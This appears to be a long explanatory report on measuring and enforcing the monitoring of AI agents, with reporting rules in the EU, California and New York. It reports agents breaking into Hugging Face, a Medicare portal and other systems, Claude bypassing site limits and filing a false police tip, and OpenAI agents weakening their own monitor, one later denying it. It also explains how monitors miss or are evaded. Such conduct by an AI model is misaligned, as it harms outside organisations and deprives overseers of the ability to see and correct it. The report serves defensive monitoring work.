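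Depending on when the page came, the monitor might have protected Hugging Face but not a customer of Modal, a cloud provider. Agents first extracted secrets from Hugging Face at 04:38 on July 11, so a page "more than a day before" could have come at any point up to early on July 10. By then, agents had already run code in an application that the Modal customer had left open, at 08:30 on July 9. They later used that application as a base for attacking Hugging Face.

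A page is also not a stop. Staff had already received one correct alert about these tests and let them run on.

OpenAI could make the claim much more convincing with little effort. It could run the July 7 version of the monitor over every test from that week and several ordinary weeks, then publish when the monitor would first have paged someone and how many of its pages would have been false alarms. An outside group should do the counting. Until then, it's reasonable to believe that the monitor would have flagged this attack, but the result isn't a sound measure of how well the monitor works.

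### Detection rules that others drew from the incident

Other companies can't read the reasoning of somebody else's agents. They have to detect the attack from its effects, and Elastic, which sells security software, has matched the published details to its own detection rules. It recommends concentrating on four outcomes:

- A program that processes uploaded data starts a command shell or a download tool.
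- Something gathers credentials from a machine's settings or files.
- Someone uses those credentials from an unfamiliar place, or to list secrets and permissions.
- A recently created program, or one connected with an AI tool, contacts an unusual destination, often after encoding data.

Watching outcomes is useful because the program involved may be legitimate. At Hugging Face, a trusted data-processing worker ran the attackers' commands, so a rule that exempts trusted programs would have missed them. Lists of bad addresses would also have done poorly, because the agents sent instructions and results through public websites with good reputations.

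Elastic also lists signs that an intruder is an agent rather than a person. Agents repeated actions that had already succeeded, followed skilled moves with malformed commands, and left encryption keys behind. Some searched for the names of benchmark tasks. Elastic suggests using these signs as context rather than as grounds for blocking, which is sensible because many harmless scripts also repeat actions. Elastic sells the products it recommends. It doesn't claim complete coverage or report how often the rules fire on ordinary work.

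Hugging Face released a record of the campaign, and Hatagale proposes that companies replay it in a test environment to see which of the roughly 17,600 actions first triggers their detectors. Companies should also check whether a normal data-processing job triggers them. Only 56 of the actions took data out, so a detector that recognises only the theft would have very few chances to respond.

Decoys may be the most useful addition. The post-mortem that Lee summarises recommends planting fake credentials and systems, because agents struggle to tell them from real ones, and OpenAI is adding tripwires of this kind to its research network. By 09:41 on July 10, agents had collected 14 leaked Hugging Face credentials and checked that they were valid. If Hugging Face had planted a fake one among them, the agents would very likely have tried it too, setting off an alert 19 hours before the first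 theft of secrets. The alert wouldn't have proved an attack, since security researchers sometimes test leaked credentials, but no legitimate user would have set it off.

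## Testing the monitor and finding what it misses

OpenAI could test its new monitor against a well-documented attack, which most operators don't have. They know which alerts were correct because someone checked them. To measure recall, they also need to know how many harmful cases raised no alert, and nobody has a list of those. An operator can estimate the number by staging incidents, testing the monitor on unfamiliar kinds of attack, auditing sessions it cleared, and searching old logs again.

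### Staging incidents in live traffic

The most direct way to test a monitor is to stage harmful cases and count how many it catches. Suppose a company wants to know whether it would notice a coding agent copying customer records to an outside site. A test team gives an agent fake records, tells it to copy them to a site the team controls, and runs it among the day's ordinary jobs. The monitoring staff don't know which runs are staged, but one senior manager does, so that nobody reports a test to the police.

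Using live traffic tests everything from the log to the person who stops the run. If the team stages 60 incidents, the results might look like this:

| Stage | Incidents that got this far |
|---|---|
| **Staged** | 60 |
| **Logged in full** | 57 |
| **Flagged by the monitor** | 51 |
| **Judged harmful by a reviewer** | 45 |
| **Stopped before the copying finished** | 36 |

The monitor flagged 89% of the incidents it had full logs for, but the company stopped only 60% of the thefts. The largest drop came at the last step, the response, so this company would gain more from responding faster than from improving its detector.

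Developers often test only part of the monitoring system. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which covers the model Claude Mythos Preview, was clarified three days after its publication date to explain that the red-teaming it described had covered one key component of the monitoring system, not the full system.

Staged incidents also tend to be easier to catch than real ones. OpenAI's monitor got a perfect score on a test in which an agent tries to sabotage code changes, but IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI considered it easier than real deployment in several respects.

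### The rule of three

Even a perfect score leaves room for a fairly high miss rate if the test was small. If a monitor misses a share m of incidents, and the misses are independent, its chance of catching all n staged incidents is (1 − m)ⁿ. The upper limit on m at 95% confidence is the value that makes this chance 5%:

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If a monitor catches all 60 staged incidents, its true miss rate could still be as high as 3/60, or 5%. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three, where the 3 is the natural logarithm of 20 (about 2.996), rounded up. To show that the miss rate is below 1%, the team would need about 300 incidents without a miss.

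A single miss in 60 incidents raises the upper limit on the miss rate to 7.7%. The team would need 93 incidents with no more than one miss to bring the limit back down to 5%.

The incidents also have to differ from one another. Suppose the 60 incidents are ten rewordings each of six basic ideas, and the monitor always catches either all ten versions of an idea or none. The test then has only six independent results, so the limit rises to 39%, and adding more rewordings of the same ideas would not lower it.

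The limit applies only to the kinds of incident tested. Sixty staged thefts of customer records provide no evidence about whether the monitor would catch an agent sabotaging code. The limit also applies only to the versions tested, so the team should start counting again after a major update to the agent or the monitor.

### Why benchmark scores overstate performance

Staging incidents is slow, so developers mostly rely on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of labelled examples. Benchmarks have a long and discouraging record in network security. In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why anomaly detection was so rare in working security systems despite so many promising papers.

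They argued that machine learning is much better at recognising things similar to its examples than at recognising new things. A spam filter learns from many examples of both spam and ordinary email. An anomaly detector usually has only ordinary examples and treats everything else as suspicious, which works only if those examples cover all ordinary use. Network traffic varies too much for that, even from one hour to the next.

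Mistakes also do more harm in security. A shop that recommends the wrong book loses almost nothing, but a false alarm takes up an analyst's time and a missed attack can be disastrous. Detectors could find unusual events but couldn't identify which ones were attacks. Researchers also had little good data to test on, and many used simulated traffic about ten years old.

Sommer and Paxson's argument about explaining unusual events needs updating, because a language model can now explain what looks wrong in an agent's run, though not always correctly. Their argument about unfamiliar cases has held up well, at least for classifiers trained on labelled attacks.

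Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, tested this on detectors for jailbreaks, prompt injections and other malicious prompts. The detectors were linear probes trained on activations from several open-weight models. Fomin combined 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 prompts in total, 47% of them malicious. In the usual test, the training and test prompts come from the same datasets. Fomin also ran a harder test, which trained the probe on all but one dataset, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset.

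On Llama 3.1 8B, the probe's AUROC was 0.996 in the usual test and 0.912 in the harder one. This means it ranked a harmless prompt above a malicious one in 0.4% of pairs in the usual test and 8.8% in the harder one. Across the four main models, AUROC was 0.08 to 0.165 lower in the harder test. The harder test's AUROC pools scores from separately trained probes, which may make it slightly too low. But accuracy also fell on individual datasets, by 1 to 25 percentage points.

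The likely reason is that the probes had partly learned to recognise the datasets. Many datasets were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a probe could do well by learning that anything formatted like an email from the Enron collection is harmless, without learning much about attacks. A separate classifier identified which dataset a prompt came from with 96.6% accuracy. Several standard remedies, such as giving some examples more weight in training, didn't close the gap.

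An operator can apply this method to its own data by leaving out every example of one type of attack, training the detector on the rest, and testing it on the missing type. The operator should also choose the alarm threshold without the missing examples, so that no information about them leaks into the test. The result is a better guide to how the detector will handle the next new attack, although a new attack may differ more from the training data than the known types differ from each other.

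False positives are just as hard to predict from a benchmark. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) tested prompt-injection detectors on harmless text that resembles an attack, such as a question about computer security. Adding similar harmless examples to the training data almost eliminated false positives on text the researchers had selected themselves, but barely helped on text from outside sources, which was closer to real traffic. Raising the threshold didn't help either, because some harmless prompts scored as high as the clearest attacks.

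A difficult benchmark can also exaggerate the problem of false positives. *PIDS-Bench* warns that a false positive rate on deliberately awkward examples measures how sensitive a detector is to them and doesn't predict the rate in everyday use. To find that rate, an operator has to test the detector on their own traffic.

Research on agents has a similar weakness. Hossain and colleagues scored the 85 papers in their review from 0 to 5 on four qualities. Real-world applicability averaged lowest, at 2.9, while clarity about the threat averaged 4.1. Only 3.5% of the papers dealt with the security of code that agents run, an area where many of the worst incidents of 2026 happened.

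### Auditing sessions that raised no alarm

A random audit avoids the problem of artificial examples because it uses the operator's real traffic. Reviewers read a random sample of the sessions that the monitor cleared and count the harmful ones. If one in 200 cleared sessions is harmful, reviewers who read 600 have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

Audits are much less useful when harm is rare. In the earlier example of a chat service with 10 million sessions a day, the first detector missed five harmful sessions. Reviewers would have to read about two million cleared sessions to expect to find one of them. If they read 1,000 and found nothing, then by the rule of three, up to 0.3% of the cleared sessions could still be harmful, or about 30,000 a day.

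The operator can improve its chances of finding missed harmful runs by sampling more heavily where harm is more likely. Suppose a monitor has correctly flagged 300 harmful runs and cleared a million others. In 10,000 of the cleared runs, the agent had access to production systems or scored just below the alarm threshold. Reviewers read 500 of these and find five harmful ones, which suggests about 100 in the whole group. They also read 500 of the other 990,000 and find none.

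If the larger group contains no harmful runs, the monitor's recall is 300 out of 400, or 75%. But under the rule of three, that group could contain up to 5,940 harmful runs, which would lower recall to about 5%. An operator that reported 75% would therefore be assuming that the larger group has none. The audit was still worthwhile because it found five real failures that the operator can learn from, but it didn't measure recall precisely enough to be useful.

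### Searching old logs with new detectors

When an operator builds a better detector, it can run that detector over its stored logs to estimate what the old one missed. Suppose the new detector finds 30 confirmed cases in last year's logs, and the old one flagged 20 of them at the time. The old detector's recall was about 67% on the kinds of harm the new one can detect. If both detectors tend to miss the same cases, the old detector's recall across all harmful cases is lower, because neither has found the hardest ones.

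Anthropic made several searches of this kind in 2026. On July 30, nine days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in described above, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had also gained unauthorised access to real systems, at three organisations. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the incidents by reviewing more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet.

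The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a later search that covered about 3,400 times as many transcripts as the July review and found one more incident, for a total of four. All four occurred in tests built by the same partner. This is encouraging about break-ins of that particular kind, but the count is a minimum because a search can only find what its detector recognises.

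In another search, Anthropic ran automated monitors over recent tests of unreleased models to check for agents that had broken out of the sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain a test, or exploited a mistake in its setup. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports no breakouts in tests that used the company's own sandbox tools. The monitors did find several setup mistakes that models had exploited, but none led to a compromise of outside systems.

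Anthropic also built a live classifier to detect unexpected internet access and attempts to escape a test. It blocks each flagged action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This is a good use of a past failure, because the live monitor now covers something people had found only by rereading old records.

### Anthropic's October 2026 review

On October 9, 2026, Anthropic published a review of cases in which Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use. Few resembled the break-ins Anthropic had been searching for. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes several. After a university's public analysis tool returned an error, one model exploited a flaw in the university's server to finish the calculation. Another submitted a real government form after the practice copy failed to load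 or the model accidentally closed it. A third was supposed to stop before the final submission but submitted several times because it expected another confirmation page.

Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence". The term means that when Claude can't complete a task, it works around a restriction instead of stopping (Anderson, 2026, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*).

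The false tip is the clearest case of a problem being discovered late. Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks for randomly selected webpages and carry them out. On one page, the Philadelphia police asked for information about an unsolved murder. At 11:27 p.m. on July 18, the model submitted a form in which it claimed to remember someone "matching the description", although the page had no description of a suspect.

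The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police nine days later, on October 7. The police department said the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" was unacceptable. Almost all of the delay was in detection, so a strict reporting deadline would have shortened it by about a week at most. An operator that deleted its logs after 60 days might never have found the tip.

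The tip was hard to detect partly because Claude's instructions didn't forbid submitting forms, though they did forbid logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive. A monitor that checked Claude's actions against this list could easily have treated the tip as permitted. Filling in a form was also normal for the task, so an anomaly detector that counted actions would have had little to flag. A language model reading the run would have had a better chance of catching the tip, particularly if it was prompted to check whether an action could affect somebody outside the company.

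Anthropic says the incidents had minimal real-world impact, which seems fair for this one because the police website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to investigators. But Anthropic had no control over that, and officials haven't explained why it happened. A more convincing tip might have taken up detectives' time for weeks before Anthropic knew about it.

Anthropic has since cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. For a test that doesn't need real websites, cutting off access is better than improving the monitor, because the model can't send a form to anyone.

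### Keeping the monitor outside the agent's permissions

According to Reuters' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*, OpenAI disclosed on October 20 that two of its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring during routine coding work and that one had later denied doing so.

An operator should therefore ensure that neither the agent's credentials nor any others it can obtain allow it to change the monitor's code, settings or alerts. If a job needs such a change, a person outside the team that owns the job should make it. This protects the monitor whether an agent is hostile, confused or just trying to finish its work, which is especially useful because OpenAI doesn't yet have a satisfying explanation for what its agents did.

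The same protection has to cover the workloads (programs and jobs) that an agent launches. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) reports that OpenAI found a gap in how it enforced monitoring on such workloads. OpenAI plans to require a safety case, a documented argument that the monitoring is adequate, for every category of workload. It will automatically shut down workloads that fall short.

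An automated reviewer checks the actions of OpenAI's coding agents, and OpenAI has also instructed it to block attempts to disable monitoring. This helps, but only when the reviewer recognises the attempt. It's safer for the platform that runs the workloads to attach the monitor itself and refuse to start any workload without it.

Operators also need to make sure the monitor is still working. Every hour, a separate system can send a harmless staged event through each type of workload and check that the alert arrives. If it doesn't, someone should investigate immediately. A complete failure would then go unnoticed for about half an hour on average. The test system should have its own credentials so that an agent can't fake a healthy result.

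### How much activity the monitor covers

Recall figures usually leave out activity that the monitor never receives. If c is the share of harmful runs that take place in monitored traffic, and r is the monitor's recall there, then

overall recall = c × r.

Suppose a monitor covers 99.9% of runs and has 90% recall on them. Overall recall is still about 90% if harmful runs are spread evenly, but it falls to 45% if half of them happen in the unmonitored 0.1%. An uneven spread is plausible, since unmonitored runs are often in unusual setups.

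*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) argues that developers don't disclose what fraction of their internal agent activity they monitor. OpenAI is a partial exception. It published the 99.9% figure for its internal coding agents in March, but that figure covered only one kind of activity, and the ExploitGym tests in July ran without the monitor. The paper proposes that outside evaluators measure coverage separately for the most consequential activity, such as test runs, calls from one agent to another, and work involving model weights or production systems. The evaluators could also test whether an agent can make its own traffic bypass the monitor.

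A company can start without outside help by comparing the workloads on its cloud bill with the workloads that sent logs. Any workload that appears only on the bill needs an explanation.

### What monitors detect well, poorly and not at all

| Behaviour | Detection | Reason | What helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A known attack, repeated unchanged** | Well | A signature matches it | Getting new signatures quickly |
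| **A sudden jump in calls, cost or refusals** | Well | It stands out from recent activity | A separate baseline for each type of task |
| **A harmful plan that an agent writes down** | Well, if a capable model reads it | The purpose is explicit | Avoiding training that makes reasoning less informative |
| **Slow changes** | Poorly | Each day resembles the day before | A fixed baseline alongside the moving one; a CUSUM |
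| **Harm spread over many accounts** | Poorly | Each account looks ordinary | Linking accounts by payment, timing and wording |
| **Harm that looks like ordinary work** | Poorly | Only the purpose or the recipient is different | Recording the task as given; reviewing whole runs; decoys |
| **Attacks unlike those in training** | Poorly, by an unknown amount | The detector learned from other examples | Held-out attack types; new searches of old logs |
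| **Behaviour present since the baseline was made** | Not at all, by anomaly detection | The baseline treats it as normal | Written limits on what the task allows |
| **Activity on systems without logs** | Not at all | There is nothing to examine | A list of all workloads; reports from victims |

The ratings are rough judgments that assume the operator has the right logs and someone to read the alerts. Evasion can make any of these behaviours harder to detect, so the ratings apply best to users and agents that aren't trying to hide.

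An anomaly detector can easily miss behaviour that was already present when its baseline was made, because that behaviour never causes a change. Suppose a customer-service agent has sent a copy of every conversation to an outside analytics company since its first day. The volume is steady and the address is familiar, so the detector has never raised an alarm. Each extra week of data makes the copying look more normal. To find it, someone has to list the outside addresses the agent needs for its job, without consulting its past behaviour, and compare that list with the network log.

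## What security frameworks and laws require of monitoring

The major security frameworks and laws mostly cover what to log, what to watch for and, in a few cases, how soon a company must report a serious incident. None specifies what share of attacks an operator's monitor must catch. Many are voluntary or don't apply yet, so it's easy to overestimate what the law now requires of AI companies.

### Voluntary frameworks

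Many security teams use NIST's *Cybersecurity Framework* (version 2.0, 2024), which lists results an organisation should achieve and lets it choose the methods. Under the Detect function, an organisation monitors its networks, staff activity, suppliers and software, and uses threat intelligence to interpret what it finds. Under Respond, it triages and investigates incidents, limits the damage and notifies the people who need to know. Under Identify, it receives threat intelligence from information-sharing groups.

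The framework covers all kinds of technology, so it has little on prompts or agents. NIST's Cyber AI Profile, first released as a preliminary draft in December 2025, provides some of that detail. It goes through the framework's outcomes and adds advice on protecting AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI.

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) recommends that organisations monitor how an AI system behaves in production, plan their response to incidents, and keep a way to switch the system off. It also covers harm that involves no attacker, such as harm caused by drift or by an agent that exceeds its task, which a security programme can easily overlook.

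Google's Secure AI Framework, also from 2023, recommends monitoring the inputs and outputs of generative AI for anomalies and using threat intelligence to anticipate attacks. Under principles Google added later, each agent should have a human controller, limited powers and actions that people can observe. In 2026, CISA and partner agencies issued guidance on agentic AI, advising organisations to restrict what agents can access and to keep monitoring them.

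EN 304 223, from the European standards body ETSI, is closer to a specification. Under it, operators log system and user actions and analyse the logs for anomalies, drift and signs of poisoning. It also covers monitoring a model's internal states where useful, which could include activation probes. A customer can write these provisions into a contract and check that they are met. However, EN 304 223 isn't one of the harmonised standards that will give companies a legal presumption of compliance with the EU AI Act.

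A company could follow all of this advice and still have a monitor that catches only one attack in 20. The frameworks are more useful for finding activity that nobody is monitoring. OpenAI's monitors weren't running on the ExploitGym tests in July 2026, and an honest review against any of these frameworks should have found that.

### The EU AI Act on high-risk systems

The AI Act's most detailed monitoring rules apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, assess creditworthiness or help run critical infrastructure. The Act divides monitoring duties between the provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it.

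Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system after its release. The Act lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, such as the start and end of each use and who verified the result. A company with a recruitment agent could therefore comply without keeping everything it would need to replay a run.

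Providers and deployers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Six months of logs would cover a case like Anthropic's false police tip, which the company found after 72 days, but not poisoning that stays hidden for a year.

Article 15's cybersecurity provisions require providers to take measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to attacks such as data poisoning and inputs crafted to make the model err. Under Article 26, deployers must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If they identify a serious incident, they must immediately tell the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

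None of these three articles applies yet. An amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI took effect on July 27, 2026. It postponed them to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The dates are fixed, so companies shouldn't count on another delay if the technical standards are late. A high-risk system put on the market before its date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards, though separate rules cover systems that public authorities use. A private employer's recruitment tool that goes on sale in November 2027 and never changes significantly may therefore never need Article 12 logs.

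Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers to collect and analyse data on how their high-risk systems perform after release. Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents to national authorities. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025) lists three deadlines: 15 days in general, 10 for a death, and 2 for the most urgent cases, which include serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A provider must report sooner if it establishes before the deadline that its system probably caused the incident.

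It's less clear whether Articles 72 and 73 apply now. The Omnibus postponed parts of Chapter III of the Act, but these articles are in Chapter IX, as the European Commission's *Article 73* page shows. However, Chapter III also contains the rules for classifying systems as high-risk. Until those rules apply, Articles 72 and 73 probably cover few systems, if any.

### The EU rules for the most capable models

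Article 55 of the EU AI Act has applied since August 2, 2025. It covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Their providers must assess and reduce these risks, protect the models from attack, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

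Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay" but sets no deadline in days (act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The Commission has published a reporting template and said that a report isn't an admission of wrongdoing, though this doesn't stop a victim from suing.

The definition of a serious incident causes more trouble than the deadline. DLA Piper (2025) quotes four kinds of harm: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental-rights obligations, and serious harm to property or the environment. Any one of them makes an incident serious (*AI incident notification in the EU AI Act*). But an agent can break into a company, read its files and leave without clearly causing any of the four.

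Two OpenAI incidents show how unsettled the reporting requirement is. Between May 11 and July 2, 2026, thousands of agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's used DseWiki, a German site for developers, as a noticeboard. Outside researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026), and the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it an incident report. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that OpenAI filed no formal report on another security incident, known as "RubyGems", and notes that the Act isn't entirely clear about how severe an incident must be. OpenAI's report on DseWiki doesn't show that the Act required one, because companies can also report incidents voluntarily.

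Herbosch and Bastians argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable under the Act, but that future incidents may not be. Other experts dispute whether the Act covers such cases at all, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

Even so, OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Commission about their summer break-ins before going public, as officials confirmed in TVN24's *OpenAI i Anthropic muszą złożyć wyjaśnienia*. The AI Office judged the documents they had volunteered insufficient and formally requested more. Its first requests, sent on August 29, covered security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models already on the market, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. A provider that gives incorrect or misleading answers risks a fine.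 These requests may do more to improve monitoring than the reporting duty, because the AI Office can ask how a monitor works without waiting for an incident.

### The EU Code of Practice

The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) turns Article 55 into more concrete commitments. Signing is voluntary, but companies that sign can use the Code to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, while Meta refused.

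Signatories agree to keep monitoring a model after its release. They also accept deadlines for a first incident report, which depend on the harm:

- **2 days** for serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- **5 days** for a serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and theft of a model's weights
- **10 days** for a death
- **15 days** for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment

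The countdown starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. Signatories then send updates until they have resolved the incident. They must keep incident reports for at least five years and detailed records of their risk management for at least ten, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

The five-day category matters most for agents that break into other people's systems, because it is defined by the type of event rather than the type of harm. The word "serious" still leaves the company some room to decide that a small intrusion doesn't count.

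### California and New York

In July 2025, China and the EU were the only jurisdictions that required incident reports for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, covers developers of "frontier" models, those trained using more than 10²⁶ operations. Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and send the state regular summaries of catastrophic risks from their internal use of models.

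Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury, developers must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Fines go up to $1 million per violation, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados*. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year, and a far smaller share for the largest developers.

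SB 53 sets a high threshold for reporting. Theft of model weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. The other two categories are harm from a "catastrophic risk" and a model deceiving its own developer to escape its controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is an event that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Tests designed to provoke such deception are exempt.

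Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the state has said the Hugging Face break-in didn't meet this threshold. SB 53's author, Senator Scott Wiener, thinks Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed SB 1047, a stricter bill Newsom vetoed in 2024. That bill would have required a report within 72 hours of some incidents that raised the risk of critical harm, even if no such harm had occurred yet.

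New York's RAISE Act became law in December 2025 and is due to apply from January 1, 2027. Large developers must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred. The amended law largely follows California's approach, so its shorter deadline probably won't lead to reports of many smaller incidents.

### The requirements compared

| Instrument | Status on December 5, 2026 | Applies to | What to log or watch | What to report | To whom and how fast |
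|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **NIST Cybersecurity Framework and Cyber AI Profile** | Voluntary | Any organisation | Networks, staff activity, suppliers, software | Security incidents | Whoever needs to know; no deadline |
| **NIST AI Risk Management Framework** | Voluntary | Anyone who builds or uses AI | Behaviour in production | Incidents and errors | People involved or affected; no deadline |
| **Google's Secure AI Framework** | Voluntary | Anyone who builds or uses AI | Inputs, outputs, agents' actions | Nothing specific | No deadline |
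| **ETSI EN 304 223** | Voluntary | AI developers and operators | System and user actions, changes in behaviour | Security information that users need | Users and others affected; no fixed deadline |
| **CISA and partners' guidance on agents** | Voluntary | Organisations that use agents | Agents' access and actions | Nothing with legal force | No legal deadline |
| **AI Act, Articles 12, 15 and 26** | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Events relevant to risk; attacks | Serious incidents that deployers identify | Provider first, then authorities; immediately |
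| **AI Act, Articles 72 and 73** | Probably little effect until the same dates | Providers of high-risk systems | Performance after release | Serious incidents | National authorities; at most 15, 10 or 2 days |
| **AI Act, Article 55** | Binding | Providers of models with systemic risk | Systemic risks and incidents | Serious incidents | AI Office; without undue delay |
| **EU Code of Practice** | Voluntary to sign | Signatories with such models | Systemic risks, including after release | Serious incidents, including cybersecurity breaches | AI Office; 2, 5, 10 or 15 days |
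| **California's SB 53** | Binding | Frontier developers, with extra duties for large ones | Catastrophic risks, including from internal use | Critical safety incidents | Office of Emergency Services in 15 days; a suitable authority in 24 hours if lives are in danger |
| **New York's RAISE Act** | Binding from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Similar to SB 53 | Safety incidents | New York State; 72 hours |

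### What happened at the Medicare portal

In June 2026, OpenAI asked an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health body. At around 4 or 5 a.m. on June 19, Australian time, it turned to a different target, a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) quotes OpenAI's later explanation that the agent had found a way to make the server carry out its instructions without a password. The agent read program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patient records, personal information or credentials.

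OpenAI discovered the breach on August 11 during a review of old test and training runs, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on September 10. By US dates, the agent broke in on June 18, so OpenAI took 54 days to notice the breach and another 30 to email the agency, a total of 84 days.

The email then sat in a public inbox for almost 36 hours. Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email* reports that staff checked the inbox once a day and that it attracted hoaxes. Services Australia confirmed the vulnerability on September 15, and the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator heard about it nine days after the email. Services Australia hadn't detected the intrusion itself either. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*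 (2026) reports that the government's inquiry would examine why.

### Which deadlines would have applied in the EU

Article 73 wouldn't have applied if the agent had broken into a similar portal run by a health agency in an EU country on the same dates. A general research agent isn't a high-risk system just because it visits a health website, and the rules that define high-risk systems don't apply yet.

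Article 55 is a closer fit, but OpenAI could have argued that nothing serious happened. Nobody was hurt, the portal kept working, and the agent apparently saw no personal data. OpenAI could also have cited the Act's general exclusion for research and testing before a model goes on the market. That exclusion doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", and an agent on the open internet is operating in the real world. But the Act's definition of that phrase was written for product trials, so a court could rule either way.

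The Code's five-day limit is the deadline most likely to have applied, since OpenAI is a signatory and the agent carried out what amounts to a cyberattack. If the breach counted as serious, OpenAI would have had to report it by August 16, 25 days before it contacted Australia. But the report would have gone to the AI Office, so the deadline wouldn't have guaranteed that the health agency heard about the breach.

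The health agency would have had its own duties. Mondaq's *When An AI Agent Escapes The Sandbox* explains that a victim's obligations to report data breaches are the same whether or not a human carried out the attack. Under EU data protection law, an organisation generally has 72 hours to notify the regulator after learning of a personal data breach. The NIS2 Directive requires many public bodies to give an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours. Probably neither rule would have applied to a brief intrusion that exposed no personal data. Even if one had, the time limit couldn't have started until the agency knew about the breach.

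### Which deadlines would have applied in California

SB 53 would almost certainly not have set a reporting deadline for a similar breach of a Californian state portal. The break-in caused no death or injury and far less than $1 billion in damage. If the state didn't think the Hugging Face attack qualified, even though it involved hundreds of agents and stolen credentials, this much smaller breach wouldn't have qualified either. If it had, the 15 days would have run from discovery on August 11 to August 26.

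The 72-hour deadline under New York's RAISE Act would have fallen on August 14, but the act doesn't apply until January 2027 and probably wouldn't have covered this breach either.

California also requires organisations to notify people when someone acquires their personal information, but the agent apparently acquired none. Mondaq's *When AI Becomes The Hacker* says it is unclear whether a US AI company has to notify anyone when its system causes a breach at another organisation. OpenAI might have told the state anyway, as it eventually told Australia, but it would have decided when to do so.

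### Required detection rates

All the AI-incident deadlines here start when the company discovers the incident or determines that one has occurred, so even a one-hour deadline would not have applied during the first 54 days of the Medicare case.

A minimum detection rate would be hard to enforce. A regulator that required 95% recall would have no complete list of harmful cases to measure recall against, and companies could meet the target by testing on an easy benchmark or flagging almost everything.

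Regulators could more easily require companies to disclose how they test. They could require a developer to report what share of its agent activity it monitors, how many incidents it staged, how many it missed, and how long the response took. They could also require it to review, within a week, the logs of any test with internet access. That rule would have set a deadline for finding the Medicare breach in June if it had applied to OpenAI's research agent.

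### Internal testing

The worst break-ins of 2026 happened during tests and internal research, where the law is weakest. The AI Act has an exclusion for testing. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, much of the Code's risk process centres on major deployment decisions, such as releasing a new model or significantly updating an old one. A developer might run thousands of agents for months before making such a decision.

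SB 53 is better in one respect because it requires large developers to assess the risk that a model evades oversight during internal use. But this requirement covers only catastrophic risks, and sending the state a summary every few months does not replace a monitor.

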